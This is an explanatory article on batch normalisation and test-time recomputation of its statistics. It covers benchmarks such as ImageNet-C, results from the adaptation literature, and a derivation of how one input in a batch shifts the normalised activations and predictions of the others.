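# Test-time updating of normalisation statistics and how one input can change another's prediction

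## What does a batch normalisation layer compute, and where do its statistics come from?

Batch normalisation (BN) is a neural network layer, most familiar from image classifiers, that rescales the signals inside the network by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced it as a way to train networks faster. During training, the layer recomputes the mean and standard deviation for each group of inputs. Engineers usually freeze both numbers when training ends. Some methods instead recompute them from the unlabelled inputs that the finished network is classifying, which helps when conditions have changed since training. The prediction for one input then depends on the other inputs that arrive with it.

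### The calculation

An image network is a stack of layers, each of which takes in an array of numbers, called activations, and outputs another. In a convolutional network, a layer slides small filters across its input. Each filter responds to one kind of pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, and its responses at all positions form a grid called a channel. For a single image, a layer produces $C$ channels, each $H$ positions high and $W$ wide. Hardware runs much more efficiently on many inputs at once, so software groups images into batches. A batch of $N$ images gives $N \times C \times H \times W$ activations at that layer.

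BN treats every channel separately. For channel $c$ it gathers the activations of all the images in the batch, at all positions, and computes

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{NHW}\sum_{n,h,w} x_{nchw}, \qquad \sigma_c^2 = \frac{1}{NHW}\sum_{n,h,w}\left(x_{nchw}-\mu_c\right)^2 .$$

It then replaces each activation with

$$y_{nchw} = \gamma_c\,\frac{x_{nchw}-\mu_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+\epsilon}} + \beta_c .$$

If a channel holds the four values 2, 4, 4 and 6, their mean is 4 and their variance is 2, so normalising them gives roughly −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The constant $\epsilon$, often 0.001 or smaller, prevents division by zero when a channel barely varies. The network learns the scale $\gamma_c$ and the shift $\beta_c$ along with its weights. Without these two parameters, every channel would leave the layer with mean 0 and variance 1, which might restrict what the later layers can represent. The network can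 also use them to undo the normalisation altogether if that works best.

Ioffe and Szegedy averaged over positions as well as images because a convolutional filter applies the same operation at every position, and they wanted its responses normalised in the same way everywhere. With 32 images and a 56 by 56 grid, each mean covers 100,352 activations. These come from only 32 images, so each image supplies one thirty-second of the activations.

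Batch normalisation (BN) was adopted because it speeds up training. Ioffe and Szegedy's baseline network needed 31 million training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Adding BN alone cut that to 13.3 million, and BN with a higher learning rate and a few other changes cut it to 2.1 million. They argued that without BN, each layer has to keep readjusting as the layers before it change. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) says the reason is still debated and mentions the rival view that BN mainly smooths the function that training tries to minimise.

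### Training mode and inference mode

During training, the layer computes the mean and variance from the current batch, so its output for one example depends on the other examples in that batch. Ioffe and Szegedy noted this dependence and considered it a benefit. An image is batched with different images each time it is used, so its activations vary slightly, and this noise makes the network less likely to memorise particular images. When Ioffe and Szegedy shuffled the training data more thoroughly, so that the same images did not keep appearing in the same batch, validation accuracy rose by about 1%.

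For a finished network they wanted the reverse: the output should "depend only on the input, deterministically". They replaced the batch's mean and variance with fixed values that describe the training data as a whole. These are the training statistics. Once $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ are constants, the layer shrinks to a fixed linear function of a single activation,

$$y = a_c x + b_c, \qquad a_c = \frac{\gamma_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+\epsilon}}, \qquad b_c = \beta_c - a_c\mu_c ,$$

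and no other input appears anywhere in it. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, list this as an advantage of stored averages: predictions do not depend on the rest of the batch, or on its size.

The original recipe for the training statistics was to finish training, run many training batches through the network and average the results. Common software takes a cheaper route and keeps a moving average as training goes along,

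$$\mu_c^{\text{stored}} \leftarrow \lambda\,\mu_c^{\text{stored}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mu_c^{\text{batch}},$$

with the same rule for the variance. The moving average lags behind, because it still contains contributions from earlier versions of the network. Wu and Johnson (2021), in *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, measured the damage on ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network that recurs throughout this literature. They trained it in very large batches of 8,192 images. After 30 of 100 passes through the data, the network misclassified 52.8% of validation images with the moving average, and 39.4% with statistics freshly computed from 10,000 training images. The weights were identical in both cases. By the end of training the gap had closed to 24.0% against 23.7%, so for a finished model the moving average is usually good enough. The mid-training figures are still striking, since a change in nothing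 but the stored means and variances moved the error by 13 points.

### One switch in the software

A single setting determines whether a BN layer uses the current batch's statistics or the stored moving averages. In Keras, a widely used deep-learning library, this setting is the layer's `training` argument. According to Keras' *BatchNormalization layer* documentation, the layer normalises by the current batch when `training=True` and uses the moving averages when `training=False`, the default. In PyTorch, another such library, the user calls `model.train()` or `model.eval()` to set the mode of the whole network.

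Developers normally turn off the calculation of gradients, the quantities that drive learning, when they put a trained model to use, but this does not switch the model to evaluation mode. PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* calls the two settings "completely orthogonal" and leaves it to the user to set the mode. Developers who suppose that turning off gradients freezes everything may leave the model in training mode. Its weights then stay fixed, but its predictions vary with the batch. Every pass in training mode also updates the moving averages, so test inputs change the stored values, and those changes remain after a later switch to evaluation mode.

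PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.batchnorm* includes an option, `track_running_stats=False`, that makes the layer store no averages and normalise by the current batch in both training and evaluation mode. Keras and PyTorch also define "momentum" in opposite ways. In Keras it is the weight on the old average, 0.99 by default, and in PyTorch it is the weight on the new batch, 0.1 by default. Using the Keras value of 0.99 in PyTorch would therefore make the stored statistics depend almost entirely on the last training batch.

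Using test-batch statistics, which happens here by mistake, can also be a deliberate choice, called test-time BN. It recomputes the means and variances from the inputs being classified and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Nado and colleagues call it prediction-time BN and describe it as a one-line change to the code.

### Normalisation without a batch

BN is one of several layers that share a formula. *Group Normalization* (Wu and He, 2018) writes four of them in a common notation and shows that they differ mainly in which activations share a mean and a variance. In the table, $G$ is the number of channel groups in group normalisation, 32 by default.

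| Layer | Activations that share a mean and variance | How many | Inputs involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation, training mode | One channel, all inputs, all positions | $N \cdot H \cdot W$ | All $N$ |
| Layer normalisation | All channels of one input, all positions | $C \cdot H \cdot W$ | One |
| Group normalisation | One group of channels of one input, all positions | $(C/G) \cdot H \cdot W$ | One |
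| Instance normalisation | One channel of one input, all positions | $H \cdot W$ | One |

Layer, group and instance normalisation compute their statistics from a single input, so other inputs in the batch cannot affect them. They need no stored averages and work the same way in training and at test time. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) treats layer normalisation as a function of one vector, whether or not that vector belongs to a batch.

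BN stayed popular despite this, largely because it was accurate. In Wu and He's comparison on ResNet-50, with 32 images per processor, the validation error was 23.6% with BN, 24.1% with group normalisation, 25.3% with layer normalisation and 28.4% with instance normalisation. BN's lead depended on having enough images to average over. With two images per processor, its error rose to 34.7%, while group normalisation's stayed at 24.1%.

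Ioffe and Szegedy also considered using statistics from a single example, but rejected them because they discard the absolute scale of the activations, so a faint pattern and a strong one can look the same after normalisation. Discarding scale is useful for some tasks. In *Instance Normalization* (2016), Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky adopted instance normalisation for networks that repaint a photograph in the style of another picture, because it removes the individual photograph's contrast.

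### Distribution shift and the corruption benchmarks

Training statistics suit inputs that resemble the training data. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, give examples: a hospital's X-ray machine differs from the one that produced the training images, dirt builds up on a factory camera, a self-driving car runs into a sandstorm. The kind that matters most here is covariate shift. If $p_s$ describes the training data and $p_t$ the data in use, covariate shift means that

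$$p_s(x) \neq p_t(x) \quad\text{while}\quad p_s(y\mid x) = p_t(y\mid x).$$

The inputs $x$ have changed while the relation between an input and its correct label $y$ has stayed the same. For example, the correct label for a picture of a dog in fog is still "dog", even if the training set had few foggy pictures.

Researchers usually study this with artificially degraded test images. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of corruption to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. The corruptions fall into four categories: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Each kind comes at five severities, which makes 75 degraded copies of the validation set. Hendrycks and Dietterich also released CIFAR-10-C, which does the same to a set of very small images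 in ten classes, and CIFAR-100-C is its counterpart with a hundred classes. Networks under test should not have trained on these corruptions. The corruption algorithms take no account of the classifier, so the benchmarks measure average performance under bad conditions, not performance on inputs designed to break the model.

Some corruptions are harder than others, and fog generally hides more than a change of brightness does. To put them on one scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divided a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an early deep image network. With $E_{s,c}$ for the model's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the mean corruption error is

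$$\text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}},$$

which papers give as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition. A standard ResNet-50 with training statistics scores 76.7. This does not mean that it gets 76.7% of the images wrong. Schneider and colleagues report an accuracy of 39.2% for the same model on ImageNet-C, so its actual error is about 61%, compared with roughly 24% on clean images.

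### Inductive and transductive prediction

These benchmarks usually also require the model to classify each image as if it were the only one, which Schneider and colleagues call the ad hoc setting. They proposed reporting two more scores, one where the model can use 8 images with the same corruption and one where it can use all 50,000. The model never receives the labels, and the formula for mCE stays the same.

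Learning theory has names for the two situations. Inductive learning infers a general rule from labelled data and then applies it to new cases. In transductive learning, as Derbeko, El-Yaniv and Meir (2011), in *Explicit Learning Curves for Transduction and Application to Clustering and Compression Algorithms*, define it, the learner has the unlabelled test points from the start and only needs to label those. Bronskill, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *TaskNorm*, express the difference in terms of what a prediction depends on. With $D$ for the labelled data and $x_1,\dots,x_m$ for the test inputs, the two forms are

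$$\underbrace{p(y_i \mid x_i, D)}_{\text{inductive}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{p(y_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_m, D)}_{\text{transductive}} .$$

A transductive classifier can give the same image different labels depending on which other images are in the test set, whereas an inductive classifier always gives it the same label. Test-time BN is transductive in this sense, but only mildly, because the weights stay fixed and the model uses only the current batch, which may be a small part of the test set.

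Bronskill and colleagues object to comparing transductive and non-transductive systems as equals, because transductive ones have more information. Their subject was meta-learning, in which a model trains on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. MAML, one of the best-known meta-learning methods, normalised test inputs using those inputs' own statistics. Many later methods copied this practice, and their papers rarely mentioned it as an assumption.

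## Why recompute the statistics on test data, and how much does it help?

Test-time BN often makes a network more accurate when conditions have changed since training, because it corrects activations that no longer match the stored mean and variance. But an image is no longer guaranteed to receive the same label every time.

### What a shift does inside the network

Suppose fog changes every activation $x$ in a channel to $sx+t$, with $s$ positive. The channel's mean moves from $\mu$ to $s\mu+t$, and its standard deviation from $\sigma$ to $s\sigma$. A layer that still uses the training statistics then computes

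$$\frac{(sx+t)-\mu}{\sigma} \;=\; s\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} \;+\; \frac{t+(s-1)\mu}{\sigma},$$

which has the wrong scale and no longer centres on zero. If the layer recomputes its statistics from foggy images, both changes cancel:

$$\frac{(sx+t)-(s\mu+t)}{s\sigma} \;=\; \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

The activations 2, 4, 4 and 6 from the earlier example normalise to −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. If fog halves the activations and adds 5, they become 6, 7, 7 and 8, and normalising them with the training statistics gives 1.41, 2.12, 2.12 and 2.83. In many networks the next step sets negative values to zero. Ignoring the learned scale and shift, a channel that was non-zero at one position in four is then non-zero at all four. Normalising with the recomputed mean of 7 and variance of 0.5 restores the original normalised values.

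Real corruptions are more complicated than the fog above. In *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration*, Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues (2025) proved for a simplified network with one hidden layer that a new mean and variance undo a corruption completely only if it acts on each channel as a straight-line function, as the fog does. The cancellation also assumes that the batch has the usual mix of contents, because a batch of only dogs has unusual means even in clear weather.

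Nado and colleagues looked for the effect in ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10-C. With training statistics, corrupted images pushed activations outside their training range, and the further the activations moved, the worse the predicted probabilities became. Test-batch statistics brought the activations much closer to that range. Recomputing the statistics in only the last BN layer gave worse predictions than using training statistics everywhere, so the correction has to happen throughout the network.

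Schneider and colleagues measured the distance between a ResNet-50's training statistics and the statistics of corrupted images. This distance predicted how badly the unadapted model did. Within one type of corruption, a straight line fitted to the distance estimated accuracy to within 1 or 2 percentage points on average.

### From AdaBN to test-time BN

The idea came from domain adaptation, which adjusts a model trained on one source of data to another source, often without new labels. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) first ran images of the same classes from two collections, Caltech-256 and Bing image search, through a trained network in batches of 64, and recorded only the BN means and variances of each batch. A linear classifier could identify almost perfectly from these numbers which collection a batch came from.

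Li and colleagues hypothesised that a network's weights store information about labels, while its BN statistics store information about the domain. If so, adapting a network to a new domain would only require replacing the statistics. Their method, Adaptive Batch Normalization (AdaBN), runs all the images of the new domain through the network, computes each channel's mean and variance over the whole set, and classifies every image with those fixed values. It has no settings to tune and needs no labels.

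The first gains were modest. On Office-31, which has 31 classes of objects in three domains (Amazon, webcam and DSLR camera images), AdaBN raised average accuracy from 75.5% to 76.7%. Most of the gain came from networks trained on the Amazon images, whose accuracy on webcam images, for example, rose from 70.3% to 74.2%. Accuracy fell slightly for three of the six pairings of training and test domains.

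AdaBN as first described needs the whole target collection in advance, and a deployed classifier rarely has that. In 2020, three groups tried much smaller samples. Nado and colleagues noted that large services already group incoming requests into batches. Each batch is a sample of current conditions, and the service holds it for a few milliseconds before answering, which is long enough to compute a mean and a variance but too short for retraining. With this method, their ResNet-50 reached a mean corruption error (mCE) of 60.28 on ImageNet-C. The method also slowed the decline in performance as the shift grew on Criteo's advertising data, where the task is to predict clicks.

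Schneider and colleagues had longer-lasting conditions in mind, such as the dirty factory camera in their example. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), written at the same time, treats the statistics as a record of an image's style. It reports that in a layer of ResNet-50, two clean batches of different pictures had nearly the same statistics, whereas clean and noisy batches differed more, even when the pictures were the same.

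### Blending old and new statistics

A mean computed from a handful of images is a noisy estimate. To steady it, Schneider and colleagues kept some of the training statistics. With $\mu_s,\sigma_s^2$ for the training statistics and $\mu_t,\sigma_t^2$ for those of $n$ test inputs, the layer gives the test statistics a weight $w$:

$$w = \frac{n}{N+n}, \qquad \bar\mu = (1-w)\,\mu_s + w\,\mu_t, \qquad \bar\sigma^2 = (1-w)\,\sigma_s^2 + w\,\sigma_t^2 .$$

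The user chooses $N$, and the training statistics then get as much weight as $N$ additional imaginary images, called pseudo-samples. Setting $N=0$ gives pure test-time BN, and as $N$ grows, the layer's statistics approach the training statistics. With $N=16$ and a single test image, the image's own statistics have a weight of 1/17, or about 6%.

Even that small weight helps. Schneider and colleagues reduced the standard ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 71.4 with a single input, to 65.0 with eight, and to 62.2 with all 50,000 images of each corruption and severity. In the single-input case, other test inputs don't affect the prediction, because the only test statistics in the blend come from the image being classified.

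Without the training statistics ($N=0$), the adapted model needed about eight inputs to beat the unadapted model. The score then improved quickly and levelled off after 16 to 32 inputs.

A large $N$ keeps the mean out of date, and a small $N$ leaves it noisy. Schneider and colleagues derived bounds on the expected distance between the blended statistics and the true ones. The part of the bounds that concerns the mean is

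$$\underbrace{\frac{N^2}{(N+n)^2}\,(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2}_{\text{left over from the old mean}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{n}{(N+n)^2}\,\sigma_t^2}_{\text{sampling noise}},$$

where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ now stand for the true values under the new conditions. Setting the derivative with respect to $N$ to zero gives

$$N = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2},$$

whatever the number of test inputs. If the shift has moved a channel's mean by a quarter of a standard deviation, the best $N$ is 16. If nothing has shifted, the best $N$ is infinite, so the layer should keep its training statistics. A real network has thousands of channels that shift by different amounts, so a single $N$ is a compromise. Schneider and colleagues recommend values between 8 and 128 when fewer than 32 test inputs are available. *Higher-Order Asymptotics of Test-Time Adaptation for Batch Normalization Statistics* (2025) extends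 this kind of analysis to lopsided distributions, which a mean and a variance do not fully describe.

Schneider and colleagues tested 25 standard image networks and found that recomputing the statistics improved every model family, typically lowering mCE by around 10 points. It also helped networks already trained to resist corruptions, lowering the mCE of the best ResNet-50 of this kind from 53.6 to 45.4. However, full adaptation recovered only a little under a third of the accuracy that the standard ResNet-50 lost to corruptions. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 50.7%, compared with about 76% on clean images.

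### Storing the statistics of one batch

Nado and colleagues tested whether the gain depends on computing the statistics from the images being classified, or whether other images from the same conditions work too. For each type and severity of corruption, they computed the statistics of the first batch of 500 images and used them for every later batch. Performance fell only marginally on both CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C.

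Benz and colleagues computed the statistics from 32 randomly chosen images of each corruption and severity, then held them fixed. This raised the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 48.7%. Schneider and colleagues reached 50.7% with full adaptation, so 32 images were enough for 9.5 of the 11.5 points gained.

So most of the gain does not depend on using statistics from the current batch. The statistics can be computed once, from images with the same conditions as the test images, and then kept fixed. Later images then need not affect one another's predictions, though those predictions all still depend on the images used to compute the statistics.

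Stored statistics suit only the conditions they came from. In *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview*, Li Combeau, Michel and Yamasaki (2026) trained networks on a series of domains, adapted them to unlabelled images from the next one, and then tested them on all the domains with the statistics fixed. They ran up to 18 adaptation methods on six benchmarks. For networks that kept no old training images, median accuracy on the new domain rose from 30.4% to 56.4%, while median accuracy on the earlier domains fell from 50.6% to 39.3%.

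Many of those methods also change the network's parameters, but Li Combeau and colleagues traced most of the damage to the statistics. When each test batch came from one domain and was normalised with its own statistics, accuracy on the earlier domains was 64.7%. A deployed system usually cannot do this, because it does not know which domain an image comes from.

### Where new statistics do not help

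The formula for the best $N$ implies that new statistics should hurt when nothing systematic has changed, and they did on ImageNet-v2, a newer set of photographs collected to resemble ImageNet's original test images. Nado and colleagues' ResNet-50 scored 62.02% with training statistics and 58.32% with test-batch statistics. The training statistics were already right, and a single batch could only estimate them less precisely. However, the network's confidence matched its accuracy slightly better with test-batch statistics; the average gap was 0.065 instead of 0.085.

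Schneider and colleagues found no gain on ImageNet-v2 either, and they tried three collections that differ from ImageNet in other ways:

- ImageNet-R consists of paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of ImageNet's classes. Here the error fell from 63.8% to 59.9%.
- ObjectNet shows everyday objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. The error fell only from 78.2% to 76.0%.
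- ImageNet-A contains natural photographs selected because ImageNet classifiers get them wrong. The error stayed above 99%.

Recomputing the statistics can only correct a change that many inputs share. Each ObjectNet photograph is unusual in its own way, so averaging over a batch helps little. For the same reason, the benefit almost disappeared when Schneider and colleagues shuffled all of ImageNet-C's corruptions together.

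Training on far more data can also remove the benefit. Schneider and colleagues compared versions of ResNeXt-101, a larger image network. New statistics lowered the mCE from 66.6 to 56.7 for the version trained on ImageNet alone. They made almost no difference for the same design pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images (51.7 against 51.6), and they raised the mCE of a still larger version from 45.7 to 47.3.

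Nado and colleagues saw the same reversal in a network trained with 300 million additional images. They suggest that such a large collection already contains many pictures resembling the corrupted ones, so the network's stored statistics are a better guide than those from one test batch. If so, the benefit of test-time BN depends on how narrow the original training data were.

### How it compares with newer methods

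Many newer test-time adaptation methods include test-time BN. According to the survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), methods that adapt the normalisation layers first replace the stored statistics with those of the test batch, which commonly contains 200 images on the CIFAR corruption benchmarks. These methods then add further changes, so it matters how much of their gain comes from replacing the statistics.

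Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, compared plain test-time BN with Tent, a widely used method that also adjusts each BN layer's scale and shift to make the network's predictions more confident. They tested all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C, using batches of 200 images that each came from a single combination. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

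| Severity | Training statistics | Test-time BN | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.90 | 90.37 | 90.87 |
| 2 | 81.34 | 88.33 | 89.12 |
| 3 | 74.92 | 86.50 | 87.55 |
| 4 | 67.64 | 83.38 | 84.79 |
| 5 | 56.49 | 79.56 | 81.42 |

Overall, test-time BN gained 12.17 points and Tent 13.29, so the new statistics alone gave about nine-tenths of Tent's improvement. Test-time BN added 25.94 points on noise and 14.40 on blur, but only 4.55 on weather effects, where the unadapted network was already fairly accurate. On six of the corruptions at severities 3 and 5, accuracy rose from 68.51% without adaptation to 82.27% with batches of 32, and only slightly further, to 83.62%, with batches of 512.

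In seven of the 75 combinations, test-time BN did worse than no adaptation. All seven were mild changes of brightness, fog, contrast or focus, on which the unadapted network scored 90% or more. The losses were small; at the mildest change of brightness, for example, test-time BN lowered the score by 0.79 points.

On ImageNet-C the newer methods' lead was even smaller. Mehrbod and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 at severity 3. With batches of 128, test-time BN raised accuracy from 41.6% to 52.7%, Tent also reached 52.7%, and SAR, a more conservative variant of Tent, reached 52.8%. With batches of 512, test-time BN reached 53.1%. However, they reset Tent and SAR after every batch, so neither could accumulate improvements as it normally would.

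Their own method adjusts more than the mean and variance. It divides each channel's activations into a hundred equal parts by rank and maps each part onto the corresponding range from training. The method reached 53.9%, just over a percentage point better than test-time BN. It computes the ranks from the test batch, so each prediction still depends on the other inputs in the batch.

Removing the test-data statistics is another way to measure how much they help. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports this experiment for methods in which one copy of the network, the teacher, guides the adaptation of another. Fixing the teacher's BN layers to their training statistics lowered accuracy by 5.4 to 11.1 percentage points.

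### Sound, medical scans and body signals

Results on data other than ordinary photographs are much less consistent. In *An Investigation of Test-time Adaptation for Audio Classification under Background Noise*, Shao, Liao and colleagues (2025) converted recordings of spoken words into images of their frequencies over time and classified them with a ResNet-50. On AudioMNIST, a set of spoken digits, they added exercise bike noise at a tenth of the power of the speech, and test-time BN cut the error rate from 69.40% to 15.63%. On SpeechCommands, a set of 30 spoken words, they added dishwashing noise at the same relative level, and test-time BN raised the error rate from about 33% to 82.74%.

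Shao and colleagues saw the same pattern with other background sounds and with artificial noise, so the kind of noise does not explain the difference. When they drew new training and test sets at random from SpeechCommands' training data, test-time BN helped again, lowering the error with dishwashing noise from 26.68% to 22.97%. They attribute the failure to differences between the original training and test recordings. A test set sorted by word could cause a similar collapse, because each batch would then contain only a few different words. We cannot tell from the error rates alone which explanation is right.

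Medical images often arrive one at a time, which favours blending. *Single Image Test-Time Adaptation via Multi-View Co-Training* (2025) uses the Dice score to compare methods for outlining structures in medical scans. The score is 1 for a perfect overlap with the correct outline and 0 for none. Statistics from the scan alone gave 0.6284, and BNAdapt, the blended method of Schneider and colleagues, gave 0.6559. Scores varied widely between scans, with a standard deviation of about 0.22 for both methods.

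Body signals also differ from person to person and from day to day. *Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for EMG-Based Gesture Recognition* (2026) describes a system that recognises hand gestures from electrical activity in the muscles. It blends old and new statistics, giving the new ones more weight as more data arrive from the current session. *EDAPT* (2025), a system for controlling computers with brain signals, recomputes its BN statistics from each recording alone, so other recordings have no influence through the statistics.

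*Calibration-Free EEG-based Driver Drowsiness Detection with Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reported the opposite result for detecting drowsy drivers from brain signals. When a network normalised with only the statistics of its current input, its F1-score fell to zero. This score combines the share of drowsy periods detected with the share of alarms that were correct. The best configuration kept the training statistics fixed and adapted only the learned scale and shift.

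## How does one input change the prediction for another?

With test-time BN, every input in a batch contributes to the mean and standard deviation that the layer applies to all of them. Replacing one input changes both numbers, which changes the normalised activations of the other inputs. If the change is large enough, another input gets a different label. This is called cross-input influence.

### A batch of four

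Take a single channel in which each input has one activation. Set the learned scale to 1 and the shift to 0, and ignore $\epsilon$. Four inputs have the activations 0, 1, 2 and 3. Their mean is 1.5 and their standard deviation is 1.118, so the third input's activation becomes

$$\frac{2-1.5}{1.118} = 0.447 .$$

Now replace the fourth input with one whose activation is 11. The mean rises to 3.5 and the standard deviation to 4.387, and the third input's activation becomes

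$$\frac{2-3.5}{4.387} = -0.342 .$$

In many networks the next step is a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. The third input's activation after the ReLU was 0.447 and is now 0, although the input itself has not changed.

The table gives the normalised values for several choices of the fourth activation.

| Fourth activation | Mean | Standard deviation | Input 1 (0) | Input 2 (1) | Input 3 (2) | Input 4 |
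|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.118 | −1.342 | −0.447 | 0.447 | 1.342 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.871 | −1.069 | −0.535 | 0 | 1.604 |
| 11 | 3.5 | 4.387 | −0.798 | −0.570 | −0.342 | 1.709 |
| 100 | 25.75 | 42.87 | −0.601 | −0.577 | −0.554 | 1.732 |

The mean alone determines the sign of the third input's normalised value. Once the fourth activation exceeds 5, the mean exceeds 2 and the ReLU sets the third input to zero. The larger standard deviation partly offsets the effect of the new mean. If only the mean had changed, a fourth activation of 11 would have moved the third input to −1.342 instead of −0.342. The larger standard deviation also brings the inputs closer together, so inputs 1 and 3 are 1.789 apart in the top row and only 0.047 apart in the bottom row.

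With training statistics of 1.5 and 1.118, the third input's activation would stay at 0.447 whatever the fourth input was.

### The influence formula

A derivative gives the effect of small changes in a batch of any size. Let the activations be $x_1,\dots,x_n$, with mean $\mu$, standard deviation $\sigma$ and normalised values $z_j = (x_j-\mu)/\sigma$. A small rise in $x_i$ changes the two statistics at the rates

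$$\frac{\partial \mu}{\partial x_i} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \frac{\partial \sigma}{\partial x_i} = \frac{x_i-\mu}{n\sigma} = \frac{z_i}{n} .$$

For a different input $j$, the activation $x_j$ stays where it is, so $z_j$ changes only through $\mu$ and $\sigma$:

$$\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i} = -\frac{1}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{1}{n} \;-\; \frac{x_j-\mu}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{z_i}{n} \;=\; -\,\frac{1+z_i z_j}{n\sigma} \qquad (i\neq j).$$

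The 1 in the numerator comes from the mean, and the product $z_i z_j$ comes from the standard deviation. In *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) write the dependence as a sum of the same two paths.

In the example, $z_i = 1.342$ for the 3 and $z_j = 0.447$ for the 2, so the derivative is $-1.6/4.472 = -0.358$. Raising the 3 to 3.1 should therefore lower the normalised value of the 2 by about 0.036. Computing the new mean and standard deviation directly gives a fall of 0.035. The formula is accurate only for small changes. For the jump from 3 to 11 it gives a fall of 2.86, but the actual fall is 0.79.

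*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) derives the same quantity for a single layer. The first line of the derivation agrees with the formula above, but the expansion has a minus sign where there should be a plus, which amounts to $1 - z_i z_j$ instead of $1 + z_i z_j$. With the minus sign, raising the 3 to 3.1 would lower the third input's value by only 0.009. Deep-learning software normally computes such derivatives automatically, so the error probably did not affect the paper's experiments.

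Training depends on these derivatives too. When a network trains with BN, the gradient calculation has to include each example's effect on the normalised values of the others. Ioffe and Szegedy found in early experiments that a model "blows up" if the calculation leaves out the statistics.

### Batch size, spread and outliers

The $n$ in the denominator means that one input has less influence in a larger batch. In a convolutional layer, what matters is the number of images, not the number of activations. Suppose that all of one image's activations in a channel rise by the same small amount $d$. Adding up the formula over its $HW$ positions gives a change of

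$$-\,\frac{1+\bar z_i z_j}{N\sigma}\,d ,$$

where $\bar z_i$ is the average normalised value of that image's activations and $N$ is the number of images. The size of the grid cancels out.

If $m$ inputs all push the mean in the same direction, their combined effect depends on their share of the batch, $m/n$, so ten inputs in a batch of 200 can shift the mean about as much as one in a batch of 20. The effects of unrelated inputs mostly cancel out. If each input supplies one independent activation, the mean varies from batch to batch by about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, or 7% of a standard deviation for 200 inputs. A large batch therefore protects better against chance variation than against inputs that all push the same way.

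Dividing by $\sigma$ makes channels with little variation more sensitive. The activations 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 have the same normalised values as 0, 1, 2 and 3, but raising the last activation by 0.1 in the first set changes the normalised values as much as raising it by 1 in the second. The constant $\epsilon$ limits this sensitivity when a channel hardly varies.

Because of the product $z_i z_j$, influence is strongest between two activations that are far from the mean on the same side. When they are on opposite sides, the changes in the mean and the standard deviation have opposite effects. When the 3 in the example becomes a 5, the normalised value of the 2 falls, but that of the 0 rises from −1.342 to −1.069, because the larger standard deviation brings it closer to zero. If $z_i z_j = -1$, the two effects cancel, and a small change in one activation has almost no effect on the other's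 normalised value.

Blended statistics reduce each input's influence. With the weight $w = n/(N+n)$ from Schneider and colleagues' method, where $N$ is now the number of pseudo-samples, the factor $1/n$ becomes $w/n = 1/(N+n)$, as it would be in a batch with $N$ more inputs.

### What very large activations do

In the table above, the first three values move closer together as the fourth activation grows. To find out where they end up, let $m$ of the $n$ activations equal a large number $L$. The other activations come from benign inputs, meaning unmodified inputs from ordinary users, and have mean $b$ and variance $s^2$. With $p = m/n$ for the share of large activations, the statistics of the whole batch are

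$$\mu = (1-p)\,b + pL, \qquad \sigma^2 = (1-p)\,s^2 + p(1-p)(L-b)^2 .$$

A benign activation $x$ then becomes

$$z = \frac{(x-b) - p\,(L-b)}{\sqrt{(1-p)\,s^2 + p(1-p)(L-b)^2}} .$$

As $L$ grows, the terms that contain it swamp the rest and then cancel, which leaves

$$z \;\to\; -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} \;=\; -\sqrt{\frac{m}{n-m}} .$$

If the large activations make up 20% of the batch, every benign value tends to −0.5. The limit is −0.23 for a share of 5% and −0.07 for a single input in 200. If $L$ is large and negative, the limits are positive.

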